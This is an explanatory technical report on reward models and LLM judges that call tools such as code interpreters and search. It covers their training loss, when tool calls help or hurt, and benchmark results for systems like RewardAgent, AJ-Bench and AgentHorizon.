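# Training reward models to decide when and how to call tools

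## What a tool-calling reward model is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several answers. A tool-calling reward model can also run an outside program, such as a code interpreter, search engine or document reader, before it scores an answer. Most reward models cannot use tools and rely on the text of the answer and what they learned in training, which may be enough to judge tone or clarity but is less reliable for checking a long multiplication or a drug dose that changed last year.

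Researchers have been training reward models to call tools since at least 2023, when Li, Chai and colleagues presented Themis in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Themis learned to use seven tools from recorded examples. By 2025 other groups had turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own tool calls and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

### Learning a score from pairs

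Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. So RLHF collects human comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and trains the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

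The usual design, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, takes an existing language model and adds one small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

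$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer that the human labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected. The score that the reward model gives to an answer $y$ is $r_\theta(x, y)$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result reads as a probability. Training then minimises the pairwise ranking loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

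$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 when the better answer leads by 2 points and rises to about 2.13 when it trails by 2, in which case training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

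The loss also doesn't account for *why* the labeller preferred an answer. If the preferred answers in the data happen to be longer, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length, and the formula doesn't require it to check whether an answer's claims are true.

### From a bare score to a written judgment

In this report, a judge is a language model that serves as a reward model and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The simplest kind needs no extra training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model instructions, a question and one or more answers, and asks for a short comparison followed by a decision. Researchers have since trained models specifically to judge, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

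*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines three formats for judging. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise judging, the most common format, it picks the better of two answers. In listwise judging, it picks the best of three or more.

Whether written reasoning beats a bare score depends on the test, and reasoning seems to help when the answer has to be worked out. Lambert notes that generative reward models, another name for judges, tend to trail conventional ones on benchmarks built for reward models. Xu and colleagues' comparison tables only partly support this. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, a conventional reward model with 27 billion parameters (Skywork-Gemma-2) ranks 93.8% of pairs correctly, while a reasoning judge with 7 billion (RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill) ranks 80.1%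 correctly. On PPE Correctness, a set of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following questions with checkable answers, the conventional model drops to 54.7%, close to chance, and the judge reaches 66.9%.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary judge as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is here the thing being evaluated, $C$ is its context (such as a rubric or a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge can use only what is in $x$, in $C$ or in its weights, so it cannot supply a fact that is missing from all three. Conventional reward models have the same limit, which affects both in a few recurring situations.

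When a task needs exact counting or arithmetic, a language model can easily get a long tally or product slightly wrong, because it reads and writes text in chunks and has no built-in counter. A longer chain of written reasoning adds more chances to make a mistake.

A judge without tools can also struggle with facts that are recent, specialised or absent from its training. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models as judges on pairs of long answers to medical questions. Without tools, GPT-4o picked the better answer 44% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 33%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models tended to prefer the worse answer, perhaps because it read more smoothly. Some labels may be wrong, though, because the "better" answer in each pair was the one a language model wrote using a reference document, which makes it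 likely to be more accurate but doesn't guarantee it.

Tools can also help a judge find details in long documents and images. The judge may already have the evidence, but as one line in a hundred pages or a small label in the corner of a chart. You et al. describe judges that crop images, extract printed text or reopen a particular page, so that the verdict rests on a passage the judge can point to rather than a general impression.

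### Tool calls and trajectories

A tool call is a request by the judge to an outside program. The judge writes the request in an agreed format, such as a block of Python code or the name of a search tool with a query. The software running the judge recognises the format, pauses the judge, runs the program and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the judge reads next. The judge then continues writing and may make further calls.

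The full record of one judgment is its trajectory. Xu and colleagues, whose judge can run Python, treat it as a chain of steps with a verdict at the end. For a judgment with $T$ steps the chain looks like this:

$$(r_1, c_1, o_1) \rightarrow (r_2, c_2, o_2) \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow (r_T, c_T, o_T) \rightarrow a$$

Each $r$ stands for a stretch of reasoning in ordinary language (no longer a score), each $c$ for the code the judge writes, each $o$ for the interpreter's output, and $a$ for the verdict. At each step, the judge writes the next $r$ and $c$ based on the prompt, the answers and the record so far, and the interpreter returns $o$. After the last step, the judge writes its verdict. The judge in *OpenReward* follows the same loop with retrieval tools. Hu and colleagues describe it as a series of decisions in which the judge uses the question, the two answers and the evidence so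 far to either pick another tool or stop and choose an answer.

In a count across 34 judges with tools, You et al. found that code execution and search were the most common tools by some margin. Their survey is broader than the subject of this report because it includes judges that follow a checking procedure that a developer wrote in advance, whereas a trained tool-calling reward model has to learn its procedure.

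### An example: counting the letter O

One test case in Xu and colleagues' paper shows the loop in its shortest form. The user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. It must be in English, entirely in capitals, and contain the letter O at least 40 times. The judge has to choose between two drafts, A and B.

The trained judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, first writes that it will check the capitals and count the Os. It then writes a few lines of Python that count the character "O" in each letter and compare each letter with a copy of itself converted to capitals. The two match only if the original has no lower-case characters. The interpreter returns 58 Os and a match for letter A, and 60 Os and no match for letter B, which contains some stray lower-case text. The judge correctly chooses A.

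Qwen3-8B, the model that judge was trained from, evaluated the same case without tools. It went through the letters phrase by phrase, counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, and concluded that both failed. It also accepted B's capitals as correct. It then said that B had more Os than A, contradicting its own counts, and chose B.

The comparison with the capitalised copy decided this case. Both letters had counts well over 40, and a judge that had only counted would have had a slight reason to prefer B. The judge therefore had to choose the right check as well as run it. It didn't use the interpreter for the third requirement, that the letter be in English, because it could check that by reading.

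A single example that researchers chose to print is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. But across the full set of instruction-following pairs it comes from, Qwen3-8B without tools picked the right answer only 58.4% of the time.

### Reward models that grade tool calls

Several systems with similar names score the tool calls that *another* model makes, and call no tools themselves. ToolRM, from Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, reads a conversation and two candidate responses containing function calls, and picks the better response. (*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) cites a separate paper on outcome reward models for tool-calling language models that also uses the name ToolRM.) Agent-RRM, from Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, reads the whole record of an agent's work and returns reasoning, a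 critique and a score between 0 and 1. The project's six tools, which include a search engine and a file reader, belong to the agent. The Tool-call Reward Model of Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, scores each call after training on labels that count a call as good only if it was both necessary and well executed. The quickest way to tell the two families apart is to check whether the model being evaluated or the evaluator made the calls in the record.

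### When to call and how to call

A judge with tools has two skills to learn, and it can be good at one and bad at the other. The first is deciding *when* to call a tool. Some verdicts depend on a check, but running a search before comparing two birthday poems wastes time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) studies language models that solve tasks rather than judge answers, but its three reasons for needing a tool apply reasonably well to judges: the computation is too large to do unaided, the knowledge lies outside what the model learned, or the task must be executed more reliably than free-form writing allows. The paper also reports that models with tools tend to call them indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly.

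The second is *how* to call, which Li and colleagues break into choosing the tool, filling in its arguments and working the result into the reasoning that follows. Each part can fail separately. A judge may search the web for a sum it should have computed, send a search query too vague to return anything useful, or misread a clear result. In the letter example, a judge that counted Os and never tested for capitals would have called the tool at the right time but run the wrong check.

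Together these habits make up the judge's calling policy, meaning its learned tendencies in whether to call a tool, which one to pick, and how to fill in the arguments.

### Needless and skipped calls

A tool call is needless if the verdict would have been just as good without it. A call is skipped if the judge did not make it and it would have corrected the verdict. Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, so identifying these calls requires running the judge with and without the call rather than examining a single trajectory.

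Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, do this for language models answering questions. They run each model once with no tool, once with a compulsory call and once with a free choice. The utility of the tool on a given question is the score with it minus the score without it:

$$\Delta^\star(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$$

with AT for "always tool" and NT for "no tool". A judge's verdict is simply right or wrong, so if a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, only four cases are possible.

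| Verdict without the call | Verdict with the call | If the judge calls | If the judge does not call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful call | Skipped call |
| Right | Right | Needless call | Sound decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | Needless call | Nothing lost |
| Right | Wrong | Needless and harmful call | Sound decision |

A search can return a misleading page that leads a judge to change a correct verdict. Wu and colleagues required the model GPT-OSS-120B to search the web for 500 requests to describe real-world entities. The search improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that had been good. Over the full set, 58% of answers stayed in the same quality band.

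When the models could choose whether to search, they erred in both directions. Mistral-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, but would have scored 0.83 by always searching. Llama-3.2-3B always searched, but would have done best by searching on 57% of requests. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of requests and scored 0.85, the same as with no search. Choosing the better of its answers with and without search each time would have scored 0.94. No real policy can expect to reach that score, because it requires seeing both answers before choosing, and some of the difference between them is chance. These models were also answering questions rather than judging answers, so the percentages may not hold for judges.

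Comparing whole runs can show that a judge's three tool calls together helped it reach the right verdict, but not which of them helped. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that inspect images by writing code, comes closer to isolating each call's effect. It compares the model's answer with and without the call and credits the call with the difference.

The definitions also depend on the judge. A calculator call that is needless for a strong model may be necessary for a weak one, and as a judge improves, it will tend to make more needless calls unless its calling policy changes too. Wu and colleagues also distinguish need from utility. Whether a model needs help depends only on the model and the task, but whether a call will help also depends on the tool, and the model has to decide before it sees the output. Small classifiers that they trained on the models' internal states predicted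 need better than the models' own reports did, but similar classifiers did not predict utility reliably.

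## Choosing between prompting a judge to use tools and training it

A developer who wants a judge to search or run code before its verdict can either prompt an existing language model, by connecting it to the tools and explaining them in its instructions, or train the model on judging tasks that include tool calls. Prompting is quicker, needs no training data and works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. But a prompted judge relies on whatever habits for calling tools it picked up in its general training. In experiments, giving such a judge tools has raised its accuracy by tens of points, left it unchanged or lowered it.

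### A fixed procedure around an existing model

Developers can leave fewer decisions to the model by writing a procedure for when to consider each tool. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for pairwise judging. The system first asks a language model short questions about each answer, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. The replies determine which of three tools run.

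The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support, by default up to three times per claim. The code tool sends the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests for a program and returns a conclusion. The mathematics tool uses the same interpreter with instructions for checking arithmetic. The team made it a separate tool because the general code tool had done poorly on mathematics in early trials.

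A language model then reads the question, both answers and all the tool outputs, and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of a judge without tools. If tools seem useful for only one answer, the system chooses at random between that judge's verdict and the tool-based one. Each tool runs at most once per answer. The team had tried designs that left more to the model, but found them too unreliable with the models of the time.

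Existing tests were too easy to show much improvement. GPT-4o without tools already ranked over 97% of the coding pairs in RewardBench correctly. Findeis and colleagues therefore built three harder sets:

- **Long factual answers (100 pairs).** GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for many facts. The researchers then put one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, into one answer of each pair.
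- **Competition programming (310 pairs).** Each pair sets a working solution from the APPS collection against a failing one by GPT-4.
- **School mathematics (116 pairs).** These are the GSM8k word problems that GPT-4o could not solve. Each pair sets the reference solution against GPT-4o's wrong one.

The tools helped most with code. Accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for a judge built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 38% to 72% for one that used the longer prompt of the ArenaHard benchmark. Part of this gain comes from removing a bias. All the ordinary judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because they favored the coding style of GPT-4, which had written every failing program. The gain would probably have been smaller if both programs in each pair had come from the same author.

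On the factual pairs, adding tools raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 63% to 81% when the prompt simply asked it to pick the better text. With the ArenaHard prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools and 80% with them, a difference of about two pairs in a set of 100. A developer could have gotten most of the benefit by rewriting the prompt. Human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time when they did not call a tie.

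Results on mathematics were mixed. On the GSM8k pairs, the tool-using judges scored around 56%, and the ArenaHard prompt without tools scored higher than all of them. These pairs are unusually hard for GPT-4o because they include only problems it had already got wrong. On RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems, tools raised GPT-4o's score from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the ArenaHard prompt.

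### Harm on ordinary pairs

A judge in regular use also sees questions that need no checking. On RewardBench's chat and safety pairs, the tools lowered each judge's accuracy by at most about 2 points. The fallback prevented much of the potential loss, because the system returned the ordinary verdict for 73.9% of these pairs, compared with at most 2.2% in the three sets built for the tools. On RewardBench's simple coding tasks, accuracy fell by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the interpreter added noise to verdicts that were nearly always right without it.

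They also read 30 of the chat and safety cases in which the system used a tool and chose the wrong answer. In 9, it picked an unsuitable tool. Some of these involved dangerous requests, where the better answer was a refusal, but the system checked the facts in both answers and preferred the more accurate one. In 18 of the 30, including 6 of those 9, the judge without tools was also wrong, so the tool failed to help rather than made the judgment worse.

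To see how much the procedure mattered, the team also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without guidance on using them. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell on all four datasets tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often stopped giving its verdict in the required format, so many pairs had no usable result. The gains in this study therefore came from the tools and the procedure together.

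### The same untrained judge with and without tools

Two papers on trained judges include, as a baseline, an untrained model that judges the same pairs with and without tools. Xu and colleagues gave their models a Python interpreter and tested them on PPE Correctness. Hu and colleagues used an existing fact-checking toolkit to give theirs search tools, and tested them on long answers about general, scientific and medical topics. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

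| Untrained judge | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pointwise | PPE Correctness | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, pointwise | PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, pairwise | PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, pointwise | PPE Correctness | 61.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, pairwise | PPE Correctness | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pairwise | Long answers | 51.3 | 53.0 |
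| Gemini-2.5-Pro, pairwise | Long answers | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, pairwise | Long answers | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | Long answers | 54.1 | 62.8 |

On average, the small Qwen models gained nothing or lost, and the larger commercial models gained, but results varied widely by task. Most of Qwen3-8B's pointwise loss comes from IFEval, the part of PPE Correctness that tests instructions a program can check, such as the capital letters and the count of Os in the earlier example. Its IFEval score fell from 57.4% to 34.0%. With the same interpreter, its score on the mathematics part rose from 64.2% to 72.4%.

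The 34% score may reflect ties rather than a preference for the worse answers, even though it looks worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues count a pointwise verdict as correct only if the better answer gets the higher score. If their tests apply the same rule, every tie counts as an error, and a judge may well give two answers equal scores when its program reports that both pass. The pairwise results fit this explanation, since the interpreter raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval accuracy by 2.4 points when the model had to choose between the two answers.

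Gemini-2.5-Flash also had mixed results in pairwise judging. It improved on PPE Correctness but did slightly worse on the other five benchmarks. The largest drop was on RewardBench, from 93.4% to 90.1%.

Giving a small model a ready-made procedure for using tools does not necessarily make it a better judge. You et al. ran VerifiAgent, a prompted system that picks a tool according to the type of reasoning a question needs, on Qwen3-8B. It scored 68.9% on RewardBench, while Xu et al. measured 79.2% for Qwen3-8B alone, even in the harder pointwise format. The two groups used different set-ups, so the gap is only approximate. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, VerifiAgent scored 80.0% on mathematics but 41.3% on chat, which suggests that a procedure for checking reasoning transfers poorly to ordinary conversation.

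### Evidence from 2026

In more recent tests, prompted judges mostly assess the work of AI agents, which may be a file or a database rather than a written answer. Zhuge and colleagues named this approach Agent-as-a-Judge in 2024 and presented a system that inspects the files a software-writing agent leaves behind. Their evidence was thin. As Findeis and colleagues point out, Zhuge's team seems to have compared the system with only one judge without tools, and You and colleagues report that its memory component brought little benefit and may have spread errors.

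Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AJ-Bench*, using 516 records of agents doing 155 tasks that involved web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they restored the computer to the state the agent had left it in, so that a judge with tools could open the document or query the database. They measured F1, which combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes it found. With tools, GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. These scores somewhat overstate how good the judges are, because a judge that passes everything gets an F1 of about 67 if half the records are successes.

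The gains depended on where the evidence was. On slide-editing tasks, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 45.1 to 76.3, presumably because it is hard to tell from a log of clicks how the finished slides look. On database tasks, its score rose by less than 2 points.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested newer models on recordings of people using desktop software. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves following each one. Matching each recording with the other instruction in its pair produced failures that look like finished work. In one, the logo is complete but contains a pentagon where the instruction specified a triangle. The median item has 121 steps.

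Each model judged the recordings in two ways. As a direct judge, it received the whole recording at once, with up to 300 screenshots. As an agentic judge, it chose which screenshots to open while working inside a harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages what it reads. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on the harder items. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so chance is 50.

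| Model | Direct judge | Agentic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points and became the best judge on these items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a leading model when Google released it in February 2026, gained almost nothing. Three of the four open-weight models lost between 5 and 13 points. On the easier items, Qwen 3.6 27B had the highest score of all (96.0) as a direct judge.

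This comparison varies more than tool access, because the harness also controls which screenshots a model sees and how much it has to keep in context. Switching between two harnesses was enough to change GPT-5.5's score by 3.7 points and Qwen 3.6 27B's by 1.2. These differences are too small to explain GPT-5.5's gain or Qwen's loss, but larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's entire change.

### Why tools help some judges and hurt others

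Broken code explains little of the 23-point fall when a small model judges with an interpreter. Xu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-8B made syntax errors at a rate of 4.95% and formatting errors at 0.97%, too few to cause that fall unless they clustered in one test. A likelier cause is code that runs but checks the wrong thing, because it raises no error and the judge may rely on its output more than it would have relied on its own reading. They do not report how often this happened.

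With search, the same weakness appears as poor queries and misread results. Hu et al. gave all four commercial and open models the same toolkit, so the tools alone cannot explain why GPT-4o gained almost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 less than 2. Both models scored below chance on the medical questions without tools, and search raised GPT-4o's score by 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 1. You et al. warn that a verdict may look well supported even when the check failed.

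With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B became slightly better at rejecting failed recordings in *AgentHorizon* (from 61.5% to 65.4%) but much worse at accepting valid ones (from 93.8% to 75.3%). One plausible reason is that a judge that opens only some of the screenshots can miss the one where the person did what the instruction asked, whereas the direct judge was given every step.

Tools can also make a strong model perform worse if it was usually right without them. The drops on RewardBench and simple coding tasks fit this pattern, as does a small experiment outside judging. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate statistics on topics such as pay and health, with and without web search. Search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this experiment, had a lower error with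 search, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

So the rule that weak models do worse with tools and strong ones do better holds only roughly. A tool helps most when the verdict depends on information that the judge is not given and cannot work out, and when the judge can call the tool correctly. GPT-5-mini gained 13 points in *AJ-Bench*, although it is not a leading model, because the finished files contained evidence that was missing from the written record.

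More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for poor tool use. When Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its score rose from 72.4 to 76.0, but at high effort it fell to 73.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with its reasoning mode on. Allowing it more rounds of interaction did help, mostly when the starting limit was low.

### What favours each choice

A developer who has to use a small open model has good reason to train it. With prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% in pointwise judging on PPE Correctness, while Xu and colleagues' trained versions of the same model scored 70% or more. With a leading commercial model, it makes sense to try prompting first, preferably with a procedure that falls back on an ordinary verdict. Tests of prompted tool use should also include a better prompt without tools, since that alone produced most of GPT-4o's improvement on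 long factual answers.

Training a judge is hard to justify for a few hundred evaluations. It is easier to justify when the judge has to score answers throughout another model's training, because every call to a large model adds expense and delay.

Scores are easier to reproduce when a team trains its own judge, because it can keep the weights fixed, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. Prompted systems also have more parts that can shift the result, including the prompt, the harness and, in Findeis and colleagues' design, a random choice when tools suit only one answer. Even with fixed weights, scores can change if the judge searches the live web. Hu and colleagues' trained judge searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which keeps results stable but leaves out anything more recent.

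A trained judge can also be hard to reuse. When Findeis and colleagues tested Themis on their own data, it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. Its code tool needs ready-made tests with each question, which ordinary answer pairs lack, and the team could not rule out a mistake in its own set-up. But You and colleagues also found Themis close to chance, at 50% to 52%, on three other benchmarks.

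Xu and colleagues trained on about 26,000 labelled pairs and Hu and colleagues on about 27,000. Where such data exists, training may help even without tools. Hu and colleagues continued training RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge that cannot call tools, on their pairs, and it scored 68.0%, higher than every prompted judge with search in their comparison. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so RM-R1 may have learned to recognise traces of that process as well as better answers.

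A developer without thousands of labelled pairs will usually have to prompt the judge, but still needs some labels to test whether the tools help. A hundred pairs were enough to detect the 18-point gain on long factual answers, but far too few to tell whether the 2-point gain was real.

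## Routing answers to specialised checking modules

Another way to limit a prompted judge's choices is to build several checking modules, each for one kind of error, and a router that selects which modules to run for each request. A fixed rule then combines their scores. Findeis and colleagues' procedure for pairwise judging also routes requests to checking modules, but a language model weighs the evidence they return. RewardAgent, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) presented in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, simply adds the modules' scores.

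### Adding checks to a preference score

RewardAgent starts with the score from a conventional reward model and adds the results of whichever checks the router picked:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \cdot r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the answer and $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the conventional model's preference score. Each $a_i$ is the score from one module, and $A_x$ is the set of modules that the router chose for this instruction. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ set how much each part counts. Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

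The router receives only the instruction, so every answer to that instruction goes through the same checks. Otherwise their total scores would not be comparable, because an answer given two checks could earn points unavailable to an answer given one.

RewardAgent has two modules, one that checks facts and one that checks explicit requirements such as a word limit. Its preference score comes from ArmoRM, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained by another group. Peng and colleagues built everything else by prompting existing language models. One version uses GPT-4o mini throughout, and the other uses Llama 3 8B, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B writing the code for the requirements module.

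### Inside the router and the modules

The router's prompt contains the instruction and a short description of each check. The model outputs a label for each check it classifies as necessary. It should select a constraint check if the instruction sets any extra requirement on the output, such as length, keywords, format or order, and a factuality check if an answer might contain claims about facts or world knowledge. The factuality description is loose because an answer to almost any request might contain such a claim, and the prompt has no examples to narrow it.

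The factuality module compares two answers in four steps:

1. A language model reads both answers and names the most important point on which they contradict each other.
2. It writes a query that would settle the point.
3. It gathers evidence, either from Google or by answering the query from memory.
4. It reads the evidence and both answers, and scores each answer for factual accuracy.

Earlier methods such as FActScore look up every claim in an answer, which takes many searches. Checking only the points on which two answers disagree takes far fewer, but the module cannot detect an error that both answers share. If each answer has its own mistake, the module may examine only one of them. The same answer could also get a different factuality score when compared with a different answer, even though the term $a_i(x, y)$ in the formula includes only one answer.

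By default, the factuality module takes its evidence from the model's memory, because live search slightly lowered accuracy. In that form, the module is a fixed series of prompts and calls no outside program.

The instruction module uses a Python interpreter as its tool. A language model lists the explicit constraints in the instruction, ignoring the main task and any unstated expectations about style. For each constraint, it writes a Python function that takes an answer and returns true or false. If a function crashes, the module sends the code and the error message back to the model for repair. The interpreter then runs the functions, and the module's score is the share of constraints that the answer meets. The repair step catches only code that crashes, so it would miss a function that counts characters instead of words.

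### A worked example

In the first section's example, a letter to a friend had to be written in English, in all capitals, with at least 40 Os. Draft A met all three requirements, and draft B had some lower-case text. Suppose B reads slightly better, so ArmoRM gives A 0.10 and B 0.13 (invented scores). The router should call only the constraint check. If the code works, it adds 1 to A's score and 2/3 to B's. The totals are then 1.10 and 0.80, so RewardAgent correctly picks A.

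Now suppose the router also triggers an unnecessary factuality check. The letters contain little to verify, so the scores are mostly noise, and the model gives A a 7 and B an 8. The outcome depends on how these scores are converted to the 0 to 1 range that Peng and colleagues describe. Their prompt specifies a number from 1 to 10, and they do not mention a conversion.

| Factuality score | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
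|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 | 0.13 + 0.67 = 0.80 | A |
| Divided by 10 | 0.10 + 1 + 0.7 = 1.80 | 0.13 + 0.67 + 0.8 = 1.60 | A |
| Used unchanged | 0.10 + 1 + 7 = 8.10 | 0.13 + 0.67 + 8 = 8.80 | B |

With unchanged scores, one point of noise outweighs the broken requirement, because the instruction module can never contribute more than 1 point in total.

### Whether the scales match

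*Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, describes the model's output as a score between 0 and 1, which seems to suit a check that uses the same range. ArmoRM rates an answer on 19 qualities, including truthfulness, verbosity and code readability, and adds up the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt.

Two scales with the same end points can differ in how far apart typical scores lie. The documentation for Argilla's *RewardModelScore* includes sample scores for two correct replies to "How much is 2+2?" ArmoRM gives 0.117 to a full sentence and 0.103 to the bare number, a gap of 0.014. Failing one of three constraints lowers the check score by 0.33, about 24 times as much. Two correct answers to a trivial question are a poor guide to the usual gap, but if most gaps are anywhere near that small, the checks almost always decide which answer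 ranks higher, and the preference score only breaks ties. An excellent answer that runs three words over the limit would then rank below a useless one that stays within it.

Peng and colleagues say that developers can replace ArmoRM with another reward model. With a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no fixed range, weights of 1 could cause the opposite problem. A polished answer might lead by 3 points and win despite failing every constraint. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to reset the weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that the weights could vary with the instruction, but leave this to future work.

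### What the modules add

The tests used answer pairs for which facts or explicit requirements should matter. The pairs came from the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench (a benchmark of pairs that differ in correctness) and IFBench, a set of 444 pairs that Peng and colleagues built themselves. For each IFBench instruction, GPT-4o wrote eight answers, and the team paired an answer that met every constraint with one that did not.

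The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone, 45.9% for GPT-4o mini as an ordinary judge, and 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The improvement over ArmoRM was greatest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer is presented more attractively, with accuracy rising from 34.6% to 60.2%.

To see where the gains came from, the team replaced each module with a single step in which the same language model scored the answer directly. They also tried an oracle setting that skips the router and always runs the module suited to the benchmark, which is factuality for RM-Bench and JudgeBench and instructions for IFBench.

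| Version and set-up | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, both modules replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, factuality module replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction module replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, complete | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, oracle | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama, both modules replaced | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
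| Llama, factuality module replaced | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama, instruction module replaced | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama, complete | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, oracle | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

In the GPT-4o mini version, the factuality module produces most of the gain on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the instruction module produces most of the gain on IFBench. The factuality module used only the model's own knowledge, so its gain comes from asking about one disagreement at a time.

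### How much a poor router costs

The gap between the complete system and the oracle roughly measures how much routing mistakes reduce the score. With GPT-4o mini, the gap is 2 to 4 points. On RM-Bench, replacing the single-step scores with perfectly chosen modules would add 21.3 points, and the router loses 3.6 of them, or about a sixth.

The loss is much larger with Llama. On RM-Bench, accuracy falls from 79.5% to 66.4%, which removes more than a third of the possible gain. On JudgeBench, it falls from 73.1% to 52.9%, below the 55.5% that the system reached with no proper modules. In the oracle setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, so its main weakness was in deciding which check to run rather than in checking facts.

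The 73.1% figure is somewhat suspect because it would put Llama 3 8B, answering from memory with help from ArmoRM, above OpenAI's o3-mini (66.6%) and close to DeepSeek-R1 (74.4%) on knowledge questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

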